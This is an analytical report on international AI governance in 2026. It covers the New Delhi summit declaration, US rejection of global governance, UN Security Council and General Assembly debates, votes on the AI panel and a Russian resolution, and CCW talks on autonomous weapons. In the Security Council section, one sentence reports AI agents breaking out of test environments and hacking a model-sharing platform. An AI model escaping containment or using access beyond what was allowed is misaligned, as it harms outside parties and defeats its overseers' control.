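On 20 February, the day before India published the declaration, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and head of the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports at least three objections from his speech. Kratsios disputed the substance of the risks, calling them "speculative". He accused forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He also argued that safety-focused policy protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

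The speech is consistent with the signature because the declaration sets up no international authority and contains no rules, so a government could sign it while rejecting global governance completely. Kratsios also welcomed the change of the summit's name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" as "clearly a positive development".

The United States also had reasons to please the host. On the same day, it signed a separate AI declaration with India, and Nolan reports that India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit. The signature is therefore evidence more of American relations with India, and of the emptiness of the text, than of American views on frontier risk. Kratsios's speech is better evidence of those views because it contains a specific objection.

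### The draft in Brussels

On 10 February, eight days before the summit's official start, the secretariat of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, sent a draft to the Council's telecommunications working party. The draft, Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text. Later edits corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "fostering" to "foster", changed an American spelling to a British one and added a comma. The draft also had a blank for the number of participating countries, which the final version omits, and the placeholders A, B and C where the final version lists the endorsers.

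The published text is identical to the Brussels draft, with no cuts, weakenings or qualifications. India's government said it had delayed publication by a day to maximise the number of signatories, but the unchanged wording shows that officials did not soften the text during that day to win over the remaining governments. However, the Brussels draft was already labelled "revised", so at least one version came before it, and governments could have traded content for signatures then.

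### Whether the hosts traded content for signatures

The table compares the four texts. For Seoul, it uses the Ministerial Statement, which has more signatories than the leaders' text and covers severe risk more fully.

| Text | Wording on catastrophic or severe risk | Commitments with a date | Signatories | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Meet again in 2024 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia (not invited) |
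| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Severe risks from help with chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade oversight | An aim to have proposals on thresholds ready for the next summit | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil, Ireland |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None; mentions risks to information integrity | None on severe risk | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, United Kingdom |
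| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None; mentions "potential security aspects" | None | 91 countries and organisations | Nigeria and Türkiye, unless they joined after the embassy's list of 89 |

From Seoul onwards, the lists of signatories get longer as the wording gets weaker. The hosts may have weakened the wording to get more signatures, or each may have wanted to talk about something else and invited more guests. Either would produce this pattern, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

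The guest lists support the second one. At Bletchley, every country that attended accepted the phrase about catastrophic harm. In New Delhi, 89 of the more than 100 countries that sent delegations signed. So the strongest wording in the series had the highest rate of acceptance. The New Delhi list is three times as long mainly because India invited far more countries than Britain had. The comparison is weaker if Britain picked governments that it expected to agree, as it may have, but strong wording didn't prevent the United States and China from signing the same text in 2023.

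The hosts had also announced their change of subject. India organised the summit around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing resources, and the declaration follows them section by section. Nolan found that some policymakers saw New Delhi as a natural continuation of Paris, where the summits had begun to turn from governance to commerce. A warning may therefore be missing from the declaration because the host never planned to include one, rather than because negotiators removed it.

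Yet a new agenda doesn't explain everything. One of India's seven themes was the trustworthiness of AI systems, and a section on that theme would normally mention risk. The Paris statement did, though it was also mostly about development. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security "with greater urgency than ever", and that none of this reached the official outcome. The constant repetition of "voluntary" also suggests that the drafters had the United States in mind, since any host would have known after Paris that it might refuse again.

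Most likely, the change of agenda explains most of the drop in safety content, and the drafters removed or avoided the rest to bring the Americans back. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because a host may choose its agenda partly by guessing what others will sign. An Indian draft from before the Brussels version could settle much of this. If it mentioned risk or safety, someone later cut those words in exchange for American support.

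The New Delhi text can't show that governments would refuse a warning about catastrophic risk, because there is no evidence that anyone asked them to accept one. The Bletchley text shows that 28 countries once accepted such a warning. The US government has since changed, so that evidence no longer applies to the United States, but it still applies to China, where the government is the same.

### The Security Council takes up the question

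Seven months after the New Delhi summit, the 15 governments on the UN Security Council had to address frontier risk directly. France, which held the Council's presidency in September 2026, called a ministerial briefing on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

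France had to establish why the Council, whose job is international peace and security, should deal with AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. If so, frontier AI is a security matter in the same way as the spread of weapons technology. Minister Barrot made the comparison openly, saying that the international community must now regulate AI, "just as with the atom back then."

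尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language article for the news agency Xinhua, that Barrot also wanted AI capabilities to advance only in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. The minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

Replying for the United States, Kratsios argued that concerns about controlling AI justified neither a pause nor new international bodies to restrain it, according to the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation also quotes his warning in the same speech that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios applied this to other forums as well as the Council, so changing the venue would not get around the American objection as he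 worded it. For example, the objection would also apply at the G20, where Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency to seek a single set of global standards, as its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite line on the UN and a more guarded one on risk. Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and opposed exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) also quotes a warning about "digital hegemony", plainly aimed at the United States. At another Council debate on 24 November, Fu again asked for support for the UN as the main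 channel and spoke against "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

France and China both named the UN, but for different purposes. Barrot wanted the UN to strengthen the supervision of safeguards. In Xinhua's reports of both speeches, Fu concentrated on equal access to technology and state sovereignty, and did not ask for outside inspection of AI developers. Their shared preference for the UN does not show that China supports the French mechanism.

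### Existence, urgency or authority

Governments may disagree about whether frontier AI poses a severe risk, how soon anyone has to act, or who has the right to act, and the Council speeches help show which of these questions divides them. The table gives the recorded positions of the Council's five permanent members, with the American position drawn partly from the New Delhi summit.

| State | Does the risk exist? | How urgent is it? | Who may act? |
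|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Capabilities should not outrun control | States together, within the UN |
| United Kingdom | Yes; Miliband said the company heads giving warnings "are right" | Safeguards have to be in place before the full benefits can follow | States together, including through the G20 |
| United States | "Speculative" in February; not directly denied in September | Not enough to justify a pause | No global structure, in any forum |
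| China | Yes, though it did not single out loss of control | Development and security should have equal weight | The UN, not exclusive groups |
| Russia | Yes, there are risks to reduce | No timetable | Each state at home; any dialogue by consensus among governments |

Whether frontier risk exists is the least disputed of the three questions. Only the United States has expressed real doubt, and its statements have varied. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Kratsios once called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" while still opposing global standards. This softer tone predates the July incident, so the incident can't be its only cause. It may also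 reflect the difference between present harms, which Washington has never denied, and loss of control, which it still doubts.

France and the United States clearly disagree about urgency, but that is a matter of degree, and new incidents can change it quickly. The disagreement about authority is more fundamental because it depends on what each government thinks other states have the right to tell it to do, and another incident wouldn't necessarily change that. The United States rejects rules from any global body, Russia wants each state to decide for itself, and China accepts the UN partly as protection against groups that would exclude it. All three could agree that a model is dangerous and still refuse to let an international body inspect it.

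This reading would be wrong if Washington rejected even a safety measure that left every decision with national governments. Incident reporting is the closest thing to a test so far. All four outside speakers at the Council briefing wanted better ways to report serious AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The speakers were the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Press accounts of the meeting don't mention any of the five permanent members rejecting the idea, and the US Treasury secretary had already said that Washington and Beijing were discussing a notification mechanism of their own.

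## How UN summaries and votes record disagreement about sovereignty

Governments often appeal to sovereignty when they argue at the UN about who may govern AI, but they mean at least four different things by it. The United States mostly means freedom from international control. China and Russia mean that states should not interfere in each other's affairs, and they want the UN at the centre of any cooperation. Many developing countries mean having enough computing power and skilled people not to depend on foreign companies. Some governments also mean the right to regulate AI themselves. Only the American meaning is an argument against a UN process as such, so an analyst who finds "sovereignty" in a speech still has to work out what the speaker's government would refuse to agree to.

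### Who means what

At the Security Council's open debate on AI in September 2025, the US representative rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The speaker also argued that heavy regulation encourages centralisation and makes it likelier that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", so the objection was partly about concentrated power, not only American independence. CSIS treats the speech as a sharper break with other countries than the US refusal to sign in Paris, when US officials had not explicitly rejected global governance. Even so, a government that objects only to centralised control could accept looser coordination. The US remarks at the New Delhi summit five months later rejected global governance altogether, which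 is harder to reconcile with such coordination.

At the same debate, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, urged states to reach a consensus on global AI governance. China's wish for a central UN role is largely compatible with its insistence on state sovereignty. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, and the UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in essentially domestic matters, unless the Security Council is enforcing its own decisions. A government can therefore back the UN as the main forum without expecting UN staff to inspect its data centres. Russia's draft resolution of November 2026 affirms the UN's central coordinating role and also supports stronger "digital sovereignty", according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

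Many African governments worry about dependence. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the Council that Africa has 18% of the world's population but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refuses to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Neither uses the word sovereignty in the UN's account, so classing their remarks under it is an interpretation. But the Group of 77 made the connection itself when the Assembly created the AI panel in August 2025. According to the UN summary of that meeting, its speaker stressed "sovereignty, equity and transparency" and named capacity-building as a core priority. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, warned more specifically in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*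 (2026) that its members may come to depend on foreign AI systems, some of them trained on those countries' own data.

The right to regulate is harder to associate with one group of countries. In November 2026, Cuba asked for developing countries to have a meaningful role in setting the rules for AI, as well as in building and using it. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, wanted a global framework to restrain "a few countries and private companies", presumably because a small country can do little about a foreign AI company on its own. The EU can do much more alone, and its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. But one government's right to regulate can look like interference to another. At the UN committee meeting where Cuba spoke, Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected to a trade text amendment that it thought was aimed at Europe's carbon charge on imports.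 The committee rejected the amendment by 110 votes to 50, according to EconoTimes.

The table applies the four meanings to the earlier hypothetical example of a duty on states to report serious AI incidents to a UN office. The answers in the last column are inferences, since nobody has publicly asked these governments this question.

| Meaning of sovereignty | Who uses it this way | Likely answer to the reporting duty |
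|---|---|---|
| Freedom from international control | United States | No to the office, though it might exchange reports directly with other capitals |
| Non-interference under a central UN role | China, Russia | Yes to the office, if each state decides what to report |
| Computing power and skills | Group of 77, Algeria, Somalia | Yes, if somebody pays for the staff and training |
| Right to regulate | EU, Cuba, Sierra Leone | Yes, if national rules can be stricter |

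Some states belong in more than one row. China, which is associated with the Group of 77, speaks about capacity as often as any of the group's members. Cuba would certainly not welcome inspectors.

### What the co-chairs called convergence

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, was the first chance for all these governments to discuss the subject in a meeting of their own. Its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they observed four areas of "emerging convergence":

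- AI holds great promise for development, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and countries build capacity, "not access alone".
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life cycle of AI.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring people together.

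Convergence that is "emerging" hasn't happened yet. Under the last point, the co-chairs still want governments "to identify areas of possible convergence", although the list is supposed to show where they have converged. The co-chairs also hope for "interoperable" approaches, meaning national rules that differ but can work together. Nearly every government can accept this because it doesn't require them to change their rules.

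"Not access alone" is the most pointed phrase in the list. A country has access when it can buy or use somebody else's system, and capacity when it can build and govern its own. The US speech to the Council in 2025 had promised benefits from the "responsible diffusion" of AI, which is closer to access. The co-chairs sided with the developing countries here, without recording that anyone disagreed.

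The co-chairs' point about the UN is also doubtful as a report of agreement. Five months before the Geneva meeting, the United States had told the Assembly that both the panel and the Dialogue went beyond the UN's mandate, so it is hard to count Washington as part of a convergence on the UN's value as a platform. The co-chairs may have meant that most participants agreed, but the four points don't include a count. Published versions of the point also differ. The UN Innovation Network's version has "a distinctive convening platform", while the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) quotes "a distinctive platform". A government that fears UN control would want "convening" kept, because it limits the platform to hosting talks.

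None of the four points on the co-chairs' list is about safety, although the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the themes on the United Nations programme. The list mentions risk only to qualify the promise of development, and the harm it mentions is mostly harm to children. The written consultation before the Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 submissions, helps explain the omission. Governments ranked capacity-building first while most other groups ranked safety first, and the co-chairs' list follows the governments' order.

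That may be because López and Tammsaar, as ambassadors working for a body of member states, gave governments' priorities more weight. Or the discussion of safety may have produced too little agreement to report. The national statements somewhat favour the second explanation. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three legal scholars compared a number of these statements and found many calls for coordination but very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. If governments said little about this, the co-chairs had little to leave out. Ranking capacity first also doesn't imply opposition to safety measures, since a health ministry short of computers can do so and still want dangerous models tested.

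### Human rights, present and absent

The same scholars found that the statements differ sharply on human rights. Those by Türkiye, Japan, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, and the Group of 77 and China do not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all asked explicitly for AI that respects international human rights law. The scholars conclude that jurisdictions disagree about the need for a global approach based on human rights. If they are right, the co-chairs' third area of convergence obscures a disagreement.

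However, the omissions are weaker evidence than they look. Uruguay delivered the Group of 77 (2026) statement, which does not mention human rights, but included them in its own statement. The group's statement contains only what its more than 130 member governments will all accept, so a few objectors can keep a term out. Japan also left human rights out of its speech, but it belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 states. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*, the coalition marked the Geneva meeting by asking governments to anchor AI governance in human rights law. Japan's speech was short, and it probably omitted the subject because it wanted to talk about something else.

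The absence of human rights language from the group's statement suggests only that at least some members would not let the group ask for it, or that the group did not think it worth negotiating over. It doesn't show which members, if any, objected, or that any of them would vote against such language in a text they otherwise liked.

The Russian draft of November 2026 complicates any attempt to sort states by the phrase. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft includes a clause under which human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The clause repeats wording from a US-led resolution that the Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. It is firmer than the co-chairs' summary,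 which requires only that respect for human rights "be considered". The EU voted against the draft, although it cares more about human rights than most.

Sponsors give up almost nothing by borrowing wording, so North Korea can do it without having changed its mind about civil liberties. Drafters can expect governments that leave human rights out of their own speeches to often accept a clause that the Assembly has already approved, but probably not a procedure for enforcing it.

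### From consensus to a vote on the panel

The Assembly had created the Dialogue and its scientific panel in August 2025 without a vote. The EU's speaker that day was pleased by the consensus and thought it showed the UN was still relevant to new technology. The consensus was possible partly because the two bodies have little power. The panel, for example, only writes an annual report on existing research.

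In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the 40 members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel. Its representative began "With sovereignty in mind" and objected to the panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The delegation wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Since a panel that summarises research can't regulate anything, the United States was probably objecting to what the panel might lead to. It probably would not have accepted a different panel either, despite the phrase "as currently constituted", because its representative also called the Dialogue an overreach.

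The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as The Republic reported. Ukraine's reason is known, but the UN's summary has no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. Another 72 members recorded no position. Some of them may have been unable to vote, because a state that owes the UN two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. Three states had just paid enough of their arrears to regain their votes.

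The 117 agreed on the names but not on what the panel is for. The EU's speaker asked the experts to protect their independence. The British speaker wanted them to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries. These requests are compatible for now, since one panel can meet them all, but they could conflict over the annual report, for example if the experts have room for either a chapter on loss of control or a longer one on access to chips.

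### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia's draft was meant to take stock of the first year of the panel and the Dialogue and confirm that member states supported them. Its 13 paragraphs all concern non-military uses. The Second Committee voted 79 to 57 on the draft, and the Assembly's plenary is due to take it up in December 2026.

The number of abstentions is uncertain. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47. Kommersant, RAPSI and Sputnik give 42, but their reports appeared within hours of the vote and rely on Russian officials or agencies, so they aren't three independent sources. The UN figure is the better one to use for now, though there is a small chance that it is a slip, because EconoTimes gives the same number for the trade text the committee approved at that meeting. The official record will settle the number, and neither figure changes the result.

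#### What the negotiators fought over

According to RAPSI, Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, said other delegations had accused the sponsors of starting a parallel negotiation, quoting the co-chairs' summary selectively and focusing too much on open-source technology. He said the sponsors had removed the most problematic passages and added proposals from several regional groups, while keeping the emphasis on development.

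These complaints match the explanations of vote quite well. The American complaint about favoured technologies resembles the dispute over open source, and the EU's complaint about a separate UN process resembles the dispute over parallel negotiations. Delegations were also arguing over selective quotation of the co-chairs' non-binding summary less than three months after it was published. Governments evidently expect its phrases to turn up in later resolutions.

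Chumakov also claimed that the opponents rejected help for developing countries and any mention of technology being concentrated in a few states and companies. None of the explanations that EconoTimes summarises gives those reasons, and a sponsor has an incentive to describe opponents this way. But the claim has some basis, because the Russian draft calls for technology transfer, whereas the co-chairs used the softer phrase "access to relevant technologies and resources". Rich countries have long resisted promises of technology transfer at the UN unless the text makes clear that it is voluntary. Some of the 57 may well have had that objection but preferred to talk about procedure.

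#### Why Washington and Brussels both voted no

The vote on the panel's members helps to separate the two. Combined with the November vote, which alone shows only two groups, it divides the main governments into three.

| Panel members, February 2026 | Russian draft, November 2026 | Who voted this way | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | United States, Paraguay | The United States opposes a UN role in governing AI; Paraguay's reason is unknown |
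| Yes | No | EU members, Japan | They want the panel and the Dialogue, but not this text about them |
| Yes | Yes | China, Russia | They want the UN at the centre, with governments in charge |

The United States would probably have voted against any text that praised the panel and the Dialogue. Deleting the passages on open source would have removed its stated objection but not its more basic objection to the two bodies. The EU had welcomed both bodies in August 2025 and again in February 2026, so it does not object to the UN as a forum. Its stated complaint was largely about timing, so a text with much the same content might pass with European votes once the separate digital talks have taken place, or if the Dialogue's co-chairs proposed it.

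The EU may have voted no because of the sponsors rather than the text. European governments have been reluctant to give Russia a diplomatic success since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and North Korea's co-sponsorship probably added to their reluctance. The EU's reported explanation doesn't mention either country, but diplomats often give a procedural reason for a political refusal. If Mexico or Zambia introduced the same 13 paragraphs and the EU still voted no, that would show it objected to the text.

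The committee voted on 12 of the 13 texts it took up at that meeting, so the fact that the AI text went to a vote was not unusual. The size of the opposition is more telling. Fifty-seven states voted against the AI text, compared with only three against the text on sand and dust storms and three against the one on trade.

#### The developing countries did not vote as one

Russian officials presented the result as a success for countries that want to develop without being dictated to by a few states and corporations. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ*, a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta. But the 79 votes in favour came from well under half the UN's members. The Group of 77 alone has more than 130 members, so even if all 79 votes came from the group,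 at least 50 of its members abstained, voted no or stayed away.

Zambia abstained because poorer countries lacked secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue, a reason that had little to do with Russia. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (2026), had raised the issue long before the vote, asking the co-chairs in April 2026 to make it easier for developing countries to attend, including by paying for travel. An objection repeated over seven months in different settings is probably sincere. It is also one of the few recorded objections that money could remove, and the amount needed is tiny compared with the cost of a single large data centre.

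### Rival groups with members in common

Outside the UN, China and the United States have each been seeking other governments' support for their own AI initiatives. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 states have reportedly signed up to it. The United States reportedly has the support of 35 states for a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership. Its chip supply alliance, Pax Silica, dates from December 2025 and also covers the minerals and energy needed to make and run chips.

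The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes the general direction well enough, but calling the two sides "blocs" would go too far. Even if no state had joined both the Chinese organisation and the American statement, well over 120 UN members would have joined neither. The two totals also measure different things. A government that joins an organisation may have to pay dues or accept duties, whereas joining a statement usually takes only a signature. The organisation's 29 members could therefore be stronger evidence of commitment than the statement's 35 signatories, depending on what the founding agreement requires of its members.

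China's decision to found its own organisation also suggests that it doesn't want the UN to be the only forum. Beijing presents the organisation as a complement to the UN, and it may become one, but it also gives China an alternative if the UN's work stalls. The United States rejects global governance but still builds international groups, which suggests that it objects less to cooperation than to forums where it can't choose the other members.

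The two camps' memberships overlap. South Korea and Israel joined Pax Silica at the start, but both associated themselves with the EU statement welcoming the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, the same day the United States voted against the panel. India, which has also joined Pax Silica, voted for the Russian draft in November. When France hosted the G7 this summer, it included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions as partners, according to Brookings. At least three of them, Brazil, Egypt and India, then voted with Russia and against every G7 member. Governments that care most about computing power and skills have good reason to accept offers from both sides, so a signature on one side's text is poor evidence that they have refused the other's.

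## How military texts record disagreement

In 2026, governments dealt with military AI under three procedures. In February they could sign or decline a declaration in A Coruña. In October they voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, and in November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) needed consensus in Geneva. The comparison is imperfect because the A Coruña text covers military AI in general, while the other two cover only autonomous weapons. But the United States took part in all three and resisted each text, and each time it left different evidence of its objections.

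### What the experts' report lost in September

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, are in five separate protocols, the latest from 2003. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. Under this wording, supporters of a treaty could hope that the elements would become one, while opponents could hope for voluntary guidelines. At the opening of the group's last session, its Dutch chair described the task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

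The chair kept a single draft, called a rolling text, and revised it between sessions. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins with the statement that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph for two years and still strike it out on the last day. The number of countries calling the text a sufficient basis for negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. But on 4 September 2026, the day the group had to adopt its report, Reuters reported that opposition from the US and Russia put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

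The group did adopt the report by consensus that day, but only after heavy cuts. The Washington Post later reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed to delete several safeguards, including a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a reference to ethical considerations, and human review of AI-selected targets. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary of the investigation for Xinhua, adds that this happened in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The two governments each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, dates the edits to the final 15 hours.

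IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) carry the same story, but all four articles depend on one investigation, so they count as one source. That source is fairly good because the newspaper spoke to three people familiar with the talks and saw documents.

The American motive may have been partly domestic. In June, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. According to Tan, several provisions of that directive resemble the deleted ones, and no new version had appeared by late September. American lawyers may have been reluctant to endorse abroad what their own department was about to rewrite. If so, the deletions show only that Washington wanted to keep its options open, not that it rejects human review of targets.

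The report kept more of the draft than coverage of the cuts might suggest. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged states to preserve the draft's prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 and its definition of an autonomous weapon in paragraph 25. On the last afternoon, delegates still spoke of paragraphs 31, 32 and 34 as containing the word "must". After the session, Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress, but still called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it had some reason to play down the damage before the November conference.

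#### A definition that may have grown

The definition in paragraph 25 also changed late, but that edit may have strengthened the text. Earlier drafts described a weapon and "functionally integrated" components, whereas the adopted text refers to components "operating together". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains the difference. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. The new wording might cover much looser combinations, including networked sensors that only sometimes help to find a target. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it.

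Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair put several interpretations on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair said that a system falls under the definition because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". If soldiers pick out a particular formation of tanks, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they tell the system to look for tanks and it decides which ones to attack, the definition still applies.

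These are only the chair's words, much like a chair's summary. They are better evidence than most, though, because the chair immediately invited comments and no delegation disputed the statement, even though delegations had good reason to contest an agreed reading of the central definition.

#### A state that joined the consensus and opposed a treaty

Türkiye was the only delegation to speak at that point. It announced that it would join the consensus, but it set limits on what it was agreeing to. Its delegate wanted "must" to refer only to obligations that each state already had. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument, and that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

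An analyst with only the adopted report would probably count Türkiye among the supporters of the elements as the basis for a treaty. The press accounts of November don't list it among the objectors either. Türkiye's explanation of position is therefore more useful than the consensus it joined. It also records Türkiye's objection to checking, and governments in this debate rarely put such objections on the record in their own names.

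### The Review Conference, draft by draft

Delegates had two proposals for the next mandate when the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol in 2027, after 25 days of negotiations. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028.

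*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next, and the table follows it from Thursday onwards. Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty.

| When | Wording of the mandate | What treaty supporters gave up |
|---|---|---|
| October, seven states | Negotiate a protocol in 2027 | Nothing |
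| 23 October, Schialer's draft | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 | A year |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | Brackets around all the operative parts, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives | Nothing yet |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules, except "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" | The certainty of a treaty |
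| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a treaty |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding content |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate" and any stated content |

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but a clear majority still supported Schialer's two-year plan early on, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, delegates were also working on a heavily qualified sentence that said the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This would have removed most of a treaty's risk for governments that think existing law is sufficient.

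Friday's phrase "framework protocol" confused people because the CCW is itself a framework convention, and nobody seemed to know how one framework would fit inside another. Dropping "framework" made the text clearer and was arguably a small gain for the treaty's supporters, but they lost both that gain and the protocol within hours.

Løvold writes that Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 draft, and that its head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The second phrase was hardly radical, since the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres had also asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video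 message.

The American objections are harder to match to specific wording. Løvold's headline names both countries, and the article describes both as chipping away at the text, but it doesn't identify a phrase that the United States refused on the last night or attribute Thursday's alternatives to anyone. The United States may have been content to leave the refusals to Russia.

#### Which of the lost words mattered most

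The loss of "protocol" probably matters more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which attracted the most attention. UN bodies have used "elaborate" for treaties before. In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. That mandate was for a convention, while the Geneva mandate is only for "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

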